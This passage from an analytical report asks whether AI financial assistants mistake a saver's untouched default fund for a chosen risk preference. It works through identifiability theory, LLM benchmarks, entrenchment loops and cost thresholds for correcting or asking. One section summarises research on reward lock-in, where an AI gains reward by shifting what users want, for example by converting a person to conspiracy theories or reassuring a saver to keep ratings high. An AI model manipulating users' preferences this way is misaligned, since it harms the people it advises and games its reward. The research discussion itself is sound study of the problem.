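A better predictor would not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a combination of aims, *R*, and a planner, *p*, which turns aims into behavior and contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, π. Suppose that one combination explains it, so that *p*(*R*) = π. Now define another planner, −*p*, which treats any aims as *p* would treat the opposite ones:

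(−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), for any *R*.

Therefore (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

Someone who wants *R* and pursues it fairly sensibly thus behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and pursues it perversely. Other combinations of goals and ways of pursuing them fit the same behavior. For example, all four accounts in the table predict the choices of the saver who would keep either a 20% or an 80% default, and would pick the 70% fund if there were no default.

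| What the saver wants | How the saver decides | Best of the funds with 20%, 50%, 70% and 80% in shares |
|---|---|---|
| A fund close to 70%, without much effort | Sensibly | 70% |
| The opposite | By doing what would suit someone with the opposite aims | 20% |
| To accept any default, and to have 70% if there is none | Perfectly | The default |
| Nothing in particular | By fixed habit | All equally good |

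More data can't show which explanation of a person's behavior is correct, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. A wrong guess can lead to terrible advice, unlike the harmless ambiguity in any measure of utility, where doubling every number leaves the best choice unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that an agent that makes no further assumptions can't rule out aims under which its plan is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

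Preferring the simplest explanation, the principle known as Occam's razor, seems to favor the absurd explanations over realistic ones. Here, an explanation is simpler if a shorter computer program can produce it. Reversing the aims and the planner adds little more than two minus signs, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. The "fixed habit" explanation needs only a list of what the person does. A realistic explanation would have to specify each bias and its strength, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The claim about reversed aims is proved for any reasonable programming language, but the claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture supported by arguments.

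People nevertheless infer one another's aims every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. Economists rely on such assumptions too. When Bhargava and colleagues called choosing a dominated health plan a mistake, they assumed that people don't want to pay more for a plan that is worse in every case, which hardly anyone would dispute. Goldin and Reck's assumption that consistent choosers want what they choose is open to argument.

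The theorem means that an assistant's conclusion about the saver depends on assumptions the assistant can't confirm from the account, and that even a more capable model would need them. Some interpretations of the saver's behavior can still be better than others.

Evidence about how someone decided can help explain their choice. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She may want to win and think her cards are probably better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that his cards are better. Her call fits both explanations, but knowing whether she was weighing the cards or watching Bob would help distinguish them. For the saver, login records and answers to a comprehension check provide similar information, though an assistant would still have to interpret them.

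### Assuming the errors or learning them

Machine learning researchers often assume that people choose noisily, so that better options are more likely but not certain. In the usual version, the chance of choosing option *x* is proportional to

exp(β × *u*(*x*)),

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At a β of zero they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the best one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists among the limitations of such models that they can't identify a person's preferences without more structure.

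Random errors tend to cancel out over many choices, but inertia does not. An assistant that used this model would again count the saver's 60 months as 60 choices and conclude that the saver strongly prefers the 20% fund.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tests whether a person's biases can be inferred along with their aims. The researchers simulated agents with five kinds of bias and compared methods by how well a planner did when it pursued the inferred aims. Assuming perfect rationality worked badly if the agent's behavior had any noise, and assuming noise worked badly if it had none. Learning how the agent planned worked about as well as the better of the two assumptions.

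The researchers suggest that assuming perfect rationality works when the agent eventually reaches the best location, because an observer can then see where it was trying to go. That assumption is less likely to work for the saver, who may never have moved toward the fund they would like best. Learning a person's biases doesn't avoid the impossibility result, because the learner has to start with some assumption about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann call a similar method a promising first try. It starts by assuming noisy rationality and adapts to the observed behavior.

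Biases can make aims easier to infer. In an example in *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so its behavior doesn't reveal which it wants more. An overly optimistic agent heads for the larger reward despite the hole. An observer who knows about the optimism can therefore learn more from this agent than from the rational one. Without that knowledge, the observer could mistake the optimism for a liking for danger.

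The model of a person's errors may not have to be perfect. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports that, under various simulated biases, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred aims when certain conditions were likely to hold. But an omission that looks small may have a large effect. When Choukhmane and de Silva left an adjustment cost of about $160 out of their model, their estimate of γ for employees whose default fund held no shares was nearly 19 instead of about 2.5.

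### Grading models on more than imitation

Researchers can check inferred preferences directly when they simulate the decision maker. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) uses simulated decision makers who are averse to disappointment, meaning that they give extra weight to outcomes that fall short of what they consider a gamble to be worth. A language model sees some of their choices and recommends choices for new budget problems, which the researchers compare with the best choices for the known preferences. The model reliably learned preferences in some regions and persistently failed in others. This is a fairer test of advice than a match rate, but it avoids the identification problem only because the researchers set the preferences themselves.

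In *Conv-FinRe*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) attempted a similar comparison with real people. Ten participants spent 30 days buying shares in a simulation, with ten companies to choose from. The researchers estimated from these purchases how much each person disliked volatility and large price falls, then ranked the companies by recent return minus a penalty for both. Language models produced their own rankings after reading a conversation built from each participant's questionnaire and earlier choices.

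| Model | Agreement with the utility ranking (1 is perfect) | Ranked the participant's actual choice first |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.73 | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.97 | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.94 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.92 | 50% |
| XuanYuan3, adapted for finance | 0.92 | 54% |

The models that best imitated participants differed from those that came closest to the utility ranking. When the models could read past conversations, GPT-5.2's rankings improved by the utility standard, while those of XuanYuan3 and Qwen2.5-72B got worse. Wang and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that these two models copied noise in people's behavior.

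But their utility standard comes from the same purchases, assuming that people choose with some randomness. If a participant always bought familiar companies, the formula would attribute some of that habit to their attitude to risk. Participants rated the accuracy of descriptions of their estimated attitudes at 7.8 out of 9 on average, but there were only ten participants. Llama's ranking also agreed with a ranking by recent returns almost as closely as with the utility ranking, so it may have reflected the market more than the participant. *Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?* (2026) introduces a pilot benchmark based on longer records of simulated trading, and requires models to infer how investors decide as well as what they will do next. It would be useful to include investors who made no trades because they weren't paying attention.

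*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared models such as GPT-4o with a large set of human decisions. The models predicted more rational behavior than people showed, much as people do when predicting one another. The study did not include retirement accounts, but a model with this tendency would probably overestimate how deliberate someone was in leaving a fund alone. Newer models may behave differently.

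### Which measures predict real behavior

In the third paper of their report, Clatterbuck and colleagues review how an AI agent might learn a user's attitude to risk, and recommend against relying on hypothetical choices between lotteries. Charles Holt and Susan Laury found that people were more cautious when the money was real, and that raising the stakes made them more cautious only when it was real. People seem to underestimate how much risk they will avoid. Frey and colleagues also found that different ways of asking rank people's risk tolerance differently.

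This need not contradict Ellis and Huang's finding that a model learns more from choices than from words, because they used choices between lotteries to predict other choices between lotteries, with money at stake in both. Predicting how someone will invest from their answers to unpaid questions is harder, so an assistant that does this is unlikely to reach 74%.

Clatterbuck and colleagues are more optimistic about asking people a general question. Thomas Dohmen and co-authors asked about 22,000 Germans how willing they were to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10. The answers measured people's overall tendency fairly reliably and helped predict what they did in experiments with real payoffs. Attitudes to risk in different areas of life, such as driving, health and money, correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor accounted for about 60% of the variation. Because all these answers came from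 the same survey, some of the agreement may reflect how people use the scale. Asp and colleagues also found that general attitude added nothing to predictions once they included impulsivity, which is another reason for caution.

Turning such answers into a portfolio is also difficult. Dohmen's team asked people how much of an imagined €100,000 prize they would invest in an asset with equal chances of doubling or halving in two years. Someone with a γ of 2.5 and no other wealth would do best to invest about €19,000. But this asset is far riskier than the stock market, and under the portfolio rule the same person would hold 74% of their savings in shares, so an assistant would be wrong to treat the €19,000 as support for the saver's 20% in shares.

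Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest sorting users into five broad classes by their answer to the general question, then adjusting within one area at a time. If a user often accepts tight flight connections, for example, the agent would not infer that they also want riskier investments. The classes are too coarse for an assistant to choose between 60% and 70% in shares, but they could still help it notice that 20% looks wrong for someone who answers 8.

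They consider actual behavior the most valid evidence, especially when it involves the same kind of decision the agent will make. An investing agent could learn from the user's trades, for example. But they also warn that a system can find meaning where there is none, because the user may not have looked at all the options the system assumes they rejected. That warning applies to the saver's fund, even though it holds real money.

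### Guessing from a profile

An assistant may have a new user's age, sex and job, but no record of their choices or description of their attitude to risk. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) tested how two small open models use such information. A third model generated 400 fictional profiles, split evenly between men and women and across four age groups. The two models classified each person's attitude to risk, divided $10 between a share fund and US government debt as that person, and chose between gambles and certain sums. The table shows the results for Llama3-8B.

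| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as risk-averse | 24.5% | 94.5% |
| Average amount in the share fund, out of $10 | $6.33 | $5.11 |
| Weight on losses in the gambles (1 means the same as gains) | 0.52 | 0.49 |

The difference between men and women was large in the first task, modest in the second and almost absent in the third. The weights below 1 also mean the simulated people cared less about losses than about gains, the reverse of loss aversion. The model did not seem to have a stable representation of each person's attitude to risk that it could use in all three tasks.

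The researchers consider the answers to the simpler tasks reasonable because other studies have found that women and older people are more cautious on average. But the profiles don't describe real people, so the study can't show whether the model was right about any individual. Labeling 94.5% of women as risk-averse looks more like stereotyping than inference. At Alcoa, such details explained very little of the variation in how employees invested.

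The proposed remedy could make this worse. The researchers trained the models to prefer statements that matched each profile's attitude to risk, but took those attitudes from the models' own answers to the first task. In the published version, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) report that this training improved results on the loss-related measures. The training may make the models more consistent, but it adds no information about what real people want.

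Without useful information about the user, a model might also fall back on its own attitude to risk. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between guaranteed sums and gambles. Newer models mostly picked the option with the higher average payoff, though Claude Opus 5 was more cautious. The study did not test whether the models' own choices influence their advice to a user whose attitude is unknown. But an assistant that always maximized the average would have a γ of zero. If it used that value in the portfolio rule, it would advise every saver to borrow as much as possible to buy shares.

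## Whether an assistant makes past inaction permanent

An assistant that misjudges a saver's risk tolerance does little harm if later evidence corrects the mistake. But the assistant may help to produce the later evidence. Entrenchment is the process by which an assistant's reading of past behavior shapes later outcomes that then seem to confirm the reading. For the saver with 20% in shares, it would work like this:

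1. The assistant treats the unchanged fund as the saver's choice.
2. In fact, the saver never considered it.
3. The assistant's estimate of γ shapes its next recommendation, or the fund it preselects on the next employer's form.
4. The saver rarely overrides the assistant.
5. The saver stays in a cautious fund, and the assistant becomes more confident that they want to be there.

There is good evidence that many unchanged holdings aren't choices, since most employees whose default fund held no shares seemed to want some. The rest of the argument is less certain and depends partly on the assistant's design.

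### Whether assistants treat holdings as choices

OpenAI and Anthropic do not say their products infer risk tolerance from holdings, but some research methods make this inference. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* assumes, as is standard, that choices reveal preferences, and argues that recommendations can improve a user's welfare only if they fit the user's observed behavior. That assumption was safe for the paper's simulated users because they actually made choices.

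Yu, Wang and Dong (2020), in *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization*, apply a similar assumption to holdings. Two of them worked at Vanguard, a large manager of retirement savings. Their method infers investors' risk tolerance from the portfolios they hold, assuming that investors are rational and that their portfolios are close to optimal. It treats each new observation of a portfolio, along with current prices, as another decision.

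The method recovered known levels of risk tolerance almost exactly from portfolios that the researchers had generated with the same model. They also applied it to 20 months of portfolios from an automated trading system and ten years of mutual fund holdings. Fund managers and trading programs regularly re-evaluate their holdings, so the assumption is plausible for them, but it is much less plausible for someone who has forgotten about an account.

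As with a target-date fund left alone for years, the saver could seem to change their mind without doing anything. If the volatility of shares rose from 18% to 30%, the same 20% would imply a γ of 3.3 instead of 9.3, and the assistant would conclude that the saver had become much more tolerant of risk.

The method also gives less weight to each new portfolio as the record grows, in proportion to 1/√*t* for observation number *t*. If the saver made their first real decision in month 61, it would get about an eighth of the weight of the first statement. (The starting weight may be large enough for the estimate to move a long way anyway.)

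*Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) simulates a robo-advisor, a program that manages investments, which doesn't treat an investor's silence as evidence of their risk tolerance. In each period, the robo-advisor either picks a portfolio itself or asks the investor to pick one, which takes the investor's time. If it doesn't ask, the investor does nothing and it learns nothing about them. It can keep investing on what the researchers call a "stale" estimate, so an early mistake could last for years, but the silence would not make it more confident in that estimate.

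The model by Alsabah and colleagues assumes that an investor's mistakes cancel out over many choices. The mistakes would not cancel out if every request arrived with the same fund preselected. The researchers say their analysis extends to investors who consistently err in one direction, but an assistant could not detect that error from the choices alone.

An assistant built on a language model may not calculate γ. It could instead save a note that the user prefers low-risk investments and read it a year later. If the note doesn't say this was a guess based on a default fund, the assistant might treat it as something the user said.

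To study how irrelevant context can distort financial advice, Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, shows GPT models a random image before they choose between stocks and bonds. Zheng suggests that prior chats and saved preferences could also distort advice, and expects the problem to matter more as assistants gain memory. The experiment is only indirect evidence about saved notes, because an image is a much cruder distraction and an accurate note can be useful.

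### One reading or sixty

Counting 60 unchanged months as 60 decisions would also distort the assistant's estimate of γ. Suppose that before seeing the account, the assistant estimates the saver's γ at about 3, with a standard deviation of 2, which gives roughly a two-in-three chance that γ is between 1 and 5. The 20% in shares implies a γ of 9.3, but the assistant treats this as a measurement with an error of 4 because the saver may have unusual expectations or money elsewhere.

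The standard way to combine the two is to weight each by one over its squared error. After *n* independent readings of 9.3,

mean = (3 / 2² + *n* × 9.3 / 4²) / (1 / 2² + *n* / 4²)

standard deviation = 1 / √(1 / 2² + *n* / 4²).

One reading moves the mean only a fifth of the way to 9.3, leaving it at about 4.3, and reduces the standard deviation to 1.8. If the assistant counts each monthly statement as a new reading, the mean is halfway to 9.3 after four months. After 60 months, the mean is 8.9 and the standard deviation is 0.5.

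Under the portfolio rule, a γ of 4.3 gives a recommendation of 43% in shares, and a γ of 8.9 gives 21%. An assistant that counted all 60 months would therefore recommend almost exactly the fund the employer had picked, and could present this as advice tailored to the saver.

The formula assumes that each month's error is independent of the others. But if the saver has $50,000 in shares elsewhere, those shares distort every statement in the same way. If half of the error variance is common to all 60 readings, they are worth only about two independent readings, and the mean is 5.1. If all of it is common, they are worth one, and the mean is 4.3.

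Even counting the record once assumes that the saver considered the fund at some point. To allow for inattention, suppose that the saver has some chance each month of looking at the options, and that one in three savers who look keep the 20% fund. The others switch out of it, and looking again adds no evidence.

If savers have a 0.5% chance of looking at their fund each month, a rate invented for illustration, 74% never look in 60 months. The other 26% look, and a third of them, about 9% of all savers, keep the fund. So only about one in ten savers with an unchanged record has made a decision. The assistant should therefore raise its estimate of γ by about a tenth of what a real decision would justify, from 3 to 3.1. The table compares this with the other approaches.

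| How the assistant treats the 60 months | Mean γ | Standard deviation | Recommended equity share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 3.0 | 2.0 | 62% |
| Allows for a 0.5% chance of attention each month | 3.1 | 2.0 | 59% |
| Allows for a 5% chance of attention each month | 4.1 | 1.9 | 45% |
| Counts them as one decision | 4.3 | 1.8 | 43% |
| Counts them as 60 independent decisions | 8.9 | 0.5 | 21% |

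If the assistant allows for inattention, its estimate can't rise above 4.3 however long the record gets, because one decision doesn't justify a higher estimate. If it counts every month as a decision, the estimate keeps climbing toward 9.3.

The false confidence also makes the error harder to correct. Suppose the saver studies the funds and gives a careful answer that is very close to their true preference. It implies a γ of 2.5, with an error of only 1. An assistant that had counted the default once would lower its estimate from 4.3 to 2.9 and recommend 63% in shares. An assistant that had counted it 60 times would lower its estimate only from 8.9 to 7.6 and recommend 24%, hardly more than before.

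### When the assistant reads its own advice

An assistant that correctly accounts for the employer's default can still make past inaction permanent if it later treats its own advice as new evidence. Suppose it estimates a γ of 4.3 and recommends 43% in shares. The saver approves the change without much thought, then forgets about the account again. Every statement now shows 43% in shares, which implies a γ of 4.3.

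If the assistant counts these statements as new evidence, its estimate stays at 4.3 but its standard deviation falls from 1.8 to 1.0 after one year and to 0.5 after five. Over those five years, the probability it assigns to the saver's γ being 2.5 or lower falls from 16% to about one in 5,000. The saver has provided only one hasty approval, and the rest of the apparent evidence repeats the assistant's own estimate.

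The new record could also mislead a different assistant that connected to the account for the first time. That assistant would see 43% in shares and a change the saver had authorized. Without knowing where the 43% came from, it would have more reason to treat this holding as the saver's choice than it would have had with the employer's default.

### How often people override advice

The saver could still break the loop by rejecting a bad recommendation. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how far people follow such recommendations. The participants, 400 employees in South Korea with workplace pensions, divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, knowing that their bonus depended on how the portfolio performed. They then saw one of two AI recommendations, chosen at random, and could revise their portfolio. Both recommendations were based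 on the same product information, but GPT-4 Turbo's was fairly aggressive and GPT-4o's was more conservative.

About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to people's final portfolios. At the same rate, if one assistant recommended 20% in shares and another 70%, their users would end up about 18.5 percentage points apart. The choice of model affected how much risk people took but had no detectable effect on their expected return relative to that risk.

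Most participants (81%) revised their portfolios. Of those, 95% moved toward the recommendation, on average by about half of the suggested amount. Adding a short explanation to the recommendation made no detectable difference. Resisting the advice was not a reliable sign of knowing better, because people who wrongly thought their own portfolio was clearly better than the AI's revised as much as others did, but fewer of their changes followed the advice.

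These results count against the claim that people just accept what an assistant recommends. But the participants had all just chosen their own portfolios, so they already had a judgment to compare with the recommendation. A saver who has never looked at the account has only the default. If the assistant recommends 60% in shares and the saver moves halfway there from a default of 20%, the resulting 40% implies a γ of 4.6. The employer's choice of fund would still affect the assistant's next estimate, even though the saver had acted.

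The experiment also can't show what happens when the assistant recommends no change. Savers who agree with that recommendation and savers who never read it both do nothing. An assistant that has mistaken inattention for caution will often give this advice, and it can learn very little from a lack of objections.

An assistant may also make people more attentive. Choi and colleagues cite a study by Bianchi and Brière, which found that automated advice in employee savings plans increased both attention and trading. If the assistant gets the saver to look at the account regularly, later months will contain more evidence than the first 60 did, even if its early recommendations are poor.

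### What AI advice has done so far

The best evidence on how AI advice adds up over a lifetime is *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had about 1,000 US adults describe their finances and write prompts asking for advice on spending and investing. They then simulated people who followed the advice of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from age 22 to 89. For each year, they took a prompt from a respondent in similar circumstances, replaced its details with the simulated person's, and turned the model's reply into amounts to spend, save and invest.

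GPT-5.2's advice would have moved most respondents closer to what standard economic theory recommends. One-third of them owned no shares, and the rest held an average of around 40% of their financial wealth in shares. Following the advice would have put more than 99% of them in the stock market and raised the proportion of wealth held in shares by 20 to 30 percentage points, with that proportion falling after age 45. GPT-5.2 would probably have advised someone with 20% in shares to hold more.

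But GPT-5.2 had no memory of earlier answers, and only 34% of respondents mentioned a dollar amount when describing their finances. An assistant with five years of a user's account history would have much more evidence of what the user had done, and so more opportunity to mistake that for what they wanted.

The advice also let people's holdings drift with the market. If someone has half of their money in shares and shares gain 20%, their equity share rises to about 55% without any trading. Choukhmane and colleagues compared the drift that markets would cause with the actual change in people's holdings when they followed the advice. The slope relating the two was 1.01, so the advice left essentially all of the drift in place. The slope was close to 0 in the researchers' model of ideal behavior, and an earlier study had estimated it at about 0.5 for real households.

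More information did not solve this. The researchers also wrote an "academic" prompt that listed every account balance, stated what to assume about markets and asked for professional advice. It improved the advice on spending, but the slope for drift was still 1.00. A likely reason is that GPT-5.2's advice was mostly about where to put new savings, with little about moving existing money. *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Vereckey's summary of the research from MIT's business school, adds GPT-5.6 to the models tested and also reports too little rebalancing.

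An assistant could therefore prolong inaction without inferring anything about the saver's γ. Suppose the saver adds $5,000 a year and the assistant recommends 65% in shares for the new money, but never mentions the original $50,000. Ignoring returns, the equity share of the whole account would rise from 20% to 35% after five years and about 43% after ten. The effect of the old default would shrink each year, so it wouldn't be permanent, but the saver would hold far less in shares than intended for most of a decade.

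The simulated people began with no savings and no default fund from an employer, so the drift finding concerns market movements and the model's own earlier advice. It does not show that GPT-5.2 would keep a real saver in a fund they had never chosen.

The study also suggests that a model can repeat the same mistake even if it has no memory. When people with low financial literacy wrote the prompts, the model recommended putting 2.35 percentage points less in shares. Following that advice led to about 4% less wealth at age 60. If those people wrote more cautiously because they didn't understand shares, their misunderstanding would affect the advice every time they asked, even if the model had no access to their accounts.

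The model recommended 3.48 points less in shares in response to women's prompts than to men's. The researchers then added random gender labels to prompts that didn't mention gender, and found that about a third of the difference came from the model's response to the label. As Vereckey reports, Choukhmane said this response could reflect reasonable inferences, which the model should ideally explain to users, or biases from its training data. Either way, the model would make the same inference about the same person year after year.

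If people followed AI advice, their records would also reflect the risk tolerance implicit in that advice. Choukhmane and colleagues calculated that a γ of 5.2 best explained GPT-5.2's advice and a γ of 5.1 best explained that of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Because their model counts future earnings, these values correspond to higher equity shares than the simple portfolio rule would give. If millions of people followed such advice, a later assistant might find their portfolios very similar and conclude that they all had much the same risk tolerance.

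Two other studies suggest that AI can get people out of inaction. In an online experiment in *The double-edged mind* (Damm, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), 374 people made investment decisions with a chatbot, a search engine or no extra source of information. *Implications of LLM Use in Casual Investment Research* (LeCompte, 2026) describes the design. Participants first chose between an ordinary share fund, an ethical one and cash, knowing only the name of each investment. They then reconsidered with whatever source they had. The chatbot was Gemini 2.0 Flash.

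People with the chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and stay in it than people in the other two groups. They seemed to find investing easier and to feel more confident about their choices. But they also used the chatbot to confirm and strengthen beliefs that the experiment had given them, even though the chatbot was not biased.

This second result matters for a saver who already thinks of themselves as cautious. They could ask the assistant why 20% in shares is sensible for someone like them, get a good list of reasons, and come away more certain. The assistant might then save the conversation as further evidence of caution. The experiment did not test that sequence, and the beliefs it gave people were not about their own tolerance for risk.

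Baldinger (2026) found more index investing and lower return losses after people adopted AI. These improvements can occur even if AI entrenches past inaction, because someone can own a cheap, well-diversified index fund and still have far too little money in it for their risk tolerance.

None of these studies tests whether entrenchment happens. Such a test would require an assistant that remembers a user, treats an unchanged holding as a sign of the user's risk tolerance, bases later advice on it, and then counts the result as new evidence. A good test would start with savers whose employers had assigned them to different default funds for reasons unrelated to their tastes. Some savers would get an assistant that could see their current fund, and others would get one that could not. If entrenchment is real, the original default should predict holdings years later more strongly for savers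 whose assistant could see their fund, including among savers who would make the same choice if they studied the options.

### A wrong record or a changed preference

Even in such a test, the savers who stayed in a cautious fund might no longer want to leave. The discussion so far has assumed that the saver's wishes stay the same while the assistant gets them wrong, but those wishes can also change. Someone who sees only small swings for ten years, and hears at every review that they are a cautious investor, may come to hate losing money. The 20% would then suit them, even though it once did not.

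There is some indirect evidence that experience can change risk tolerance. The brokerage clients in *How return and risk experiences shape investor beliefs and preferences* reported more tolerance for risk after good returns, though their beliefs about shares changed too. A saver with little money in shares has fewer chances to have that experience.

An assistant needs to know whether the saver's preference has changed or the record of it was wrong, because the right advice differs. If the saver's γ has been 2.5 all along, staying at 20% instead of 74% is as bad as losing about $590 a year. If their γ has risen to 9.3, moving to 74% would be as bad as losing about $2,200 a year. An assistant that mistook a changed preference for a wrong record could therefore do more damage than the original error.

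Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study AI systems that can change the preferences they are trying to satisfy. In their model, how a person rates an outcome depends on their state of mind, which the system's actions can alter. They show that a system that learns someone's preferences once and keeps pursuing them can produce "reward lock-in". If the person would later change their mind, the system may steer them back toward the preferences it originally learned.

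Relearning the preferences periodically may not help, because by then the person may sincerely want things to stay as they are. If only the record is wrong, a saver who learns what the funds hold will probably ask for more in shares and so expose the error. But a saver whose preferences have changed will study the same information and ask to keep the 20% fund. That answer is a good guide to what they want now, but it doesn't show whether they would have wanted it without the assistant.

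Acting on an old preference can lock it in, but it can also end it. In another of their examples, Derek wants above all to be a poet, so an assistant persuades him to become one, and he then dislikes it. Similarly, an assistant that acted on a saver's early boldness might put them in the 80% fund, where a bad year could make them cautious for life.

An assistant that aims for the user's satisfaction at each moment can also go wrong, because it may learn to change what satisfies the user. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first, and the system loses 100 points, but once he believes the theories he rewards it with 100 points each time it shows him more. Over three or more steps, the system scores highest by converting him. A financial assistant that tried to maximize its ratings might similarly learn to reassure the saver about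 the 20% fund, because a contented saver is easier to please than one who has just discovered five years of neglect. We can't tell from these small invented models how often real assistants behave this way.

Not every change is manipulation, either. In this framework, a person's state of mind includes beliefs and emotions as well as tastes, so teaching the saver what the 60% fund holds could count as influence too. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story in one of their examples, but not the mathematics, can make the same influence seem welcome. An assistant therefore can't tell whether it has educated or manipulated the saver just from a change in their choices.

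The researchers judge whether a system has influenced someone by comparing how the person's preferences develop with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. In the saver's case, if the assistant does nothing, the saver stays in the fund the employer picked. If the assistant leaves the saver there and their wishes develop as they would have anyway, it hasn't influenced them in this sense. Its record can still be wrong, and the saver can lose money because of it.

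The same baseline affects one of the safeguards Carroll and colleagues consider, which permits a course of action only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every preference the person could come to have. They acknowledge that this may leave inaction as the only permissible option. Suppose the saver has a γ of 2.5 now but could end up with a γ of 9.3. At 2.5, moving from 20% to 60% in shares would be a clear improvement. At 9.3, any move away from 20% would be a loss, so the safeguard would keep the saver in the employer's default fund.

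## Whether to correct, ask or defer

A rule that always favors inaction preserves the employer's guess about the saver, which may not help the saver. An assistant that doubts whether the saver chose the 20% fund can defer, correct or ask. Deferring means leaving the fund alone and advising as if the 20% were right. Correcting means moving the account to the equity share the assistant thinks the saver would want. All three can turn out badly, and the portfolio rule gives a way to compare how badly.

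### The price of a wrong equity share

After the deduction for risk, each dollar in the account is worth

safe return + *s* × *m* − ½ × γ × *s*² × *v*

a year, where *s* is the equity share, *m* the extra return on shares and *v* their variance. At the saver's ideal share, *s*\*, we know that *m* = γ × *s*\* × *v*. Putting this in place of *m* and rearranging gives

safe return + ½ × γ × *v* × *s*\*² − ½ × γ × *v* × (*s*\* − *s*)².

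The first two terms add up to the most the account can be worth to the saver. The last term is what the saver loses each year by holding *s* instead of *s*\*.

If the saver's γ is really 2.5, their ideal share is 74%, and staying at 20% costs

½ × 2.5 × 0.0324 × (0.74 − 0.20)² × $50,000 ≈ $590 a year.

The $590 is the net loss as someone with that γ would value it, not an amount missing from the account. The saver gives up about $1,620 a year in average returns but also avoids a good deal of risk.

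If the saver's γ is really 9.3 (9.26 before rounding), the 20% suits them, and a move to 74% costs

½ × 9.26 × 0.0324 × (0.74 − 0.20)² × $50,000 ≈ $2,190 a year.

The gap is the same in both cases, but the second mistake is worse because a cautious person minds each extra swing 3.7 times as much.

Let *p* be the chance that the saver's γ is 2.5 and the 20% is therefore an accident of the default. Deferring costs *p* × $590 on average, and a silent correction costs (1 − *p*) × $2,190. Correcting is better only if *p* is above

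2,190 / (2,190 + 590) ≈ 79%.

The balance, the variance and the gap cancel out of this fraction, leaving 9.26 / (9.26 + 2.5). The threshold is therefore the same for a $2,000 account as for a $2 million account.

This threshold is hard to reach because some savers who never opened the brochure would have liked what was in it. If that is true of one in four of them, *p* is only 75% even when the assistant is certain that the saver never looked.

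Now suppose that asking takes time and effort worth $160 to the saver, and that the answer shows for certain whether to correct or defer. Asking is better than deferring if *p* × $590 is more than $160, which is true when *p* is above 27%. Asking is better than correcting if (1 − *p*) × $2,190 is more than $160, which is true when *p* is below 93%. So the assistant should ask if *p* is between 27% and 93%.

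Most of the evidence about default funds is strong enough to justify asking the user, but not to justify correcting for the default without asking. Choukhmane and de Silva found that some employees still held no shares after two years. If these employees had the same tastes as everyone else, about 77% of them would have held some shares under a different default. If the figure were the same for a default fund with 20% in shares, it would justify a question but fall just short of justifying a silent correction.

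### How far the thresholds move

The table changes one assumption at a time. Apart from the second row, a question costs $160.

| Change in assumptions | Yearly cost of staying, if the saver would want more | Yearly cost of moving, if the 20% suits them | Correcting beats deferring above | Asking is best between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $590 | $2,190 | 79% | 27% and 93% |
| The answer stays useful for five years, so it costs $32 a year | $590 | $2,190 | 79% | 5% and 99% |
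| The plan's only other fund has 60% in shares | $550 | $1,200 | 69% | 29% and 87% |
| The bolder γ is 4, not 2.5 | $220 | $520 | 70% | Never |
| Shares earn an extra 4%, not 6% | $170 | $430 | 71% | Never |
| The account holds $10,000 | $120 | $440 | 79% | Never |

Whether to ask depends heavily on what the question costs. The $160 estimate is for changing a fund, and includes paperwork that a short conversation would not involve. If a question costs $20 of the saver's time, asking is best from 17% to 95% in every row, and over a wider range in most of them. At $160, asking about an account below roughly $17,000 is never worth it unless the answer will stay useful for more than a year.

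The assistant could also move only part of the way. Going halfway, to 47%, would remove three-quarters of the loss for a saver with a γ of 2.5 and cost a saver with a γ of 9.3 a quarter of the $2,190. That is better than making no change if *p* is above 55%. Smaller moves have lower thresholds, and a tiny one is worthwhile at almost any *p*, so under the formula some change is always better than none unless the assistant is certain that the 20% is right. Any reason to spare people small, unrequested changes to their retirement savings has to come from outside the formula.

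Reversing the default changes the result too. If the employer had picked a fund with 74% in shares, staying there would cost a cautious saver $2,190, and moving to 20% would cost a bolder one $590. The assistant should then correct silently if it thought the saver had more than a 21% chance of being cautious. The formula therefore favors avoiding too much risk, and it favors leaving people's choices alone only when those choices are cautious.

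All of this assumes that the saver answers correctly. At even odds, deferring costs $295 a year on average. If one answer in five is wrong and the assistant acts on every answer, the errors cost about $280 and the question another $160, for a total of about $440, which is much more than deferring costs. A $160 question is worth asking only if the answers are right at least about 90% of the time.

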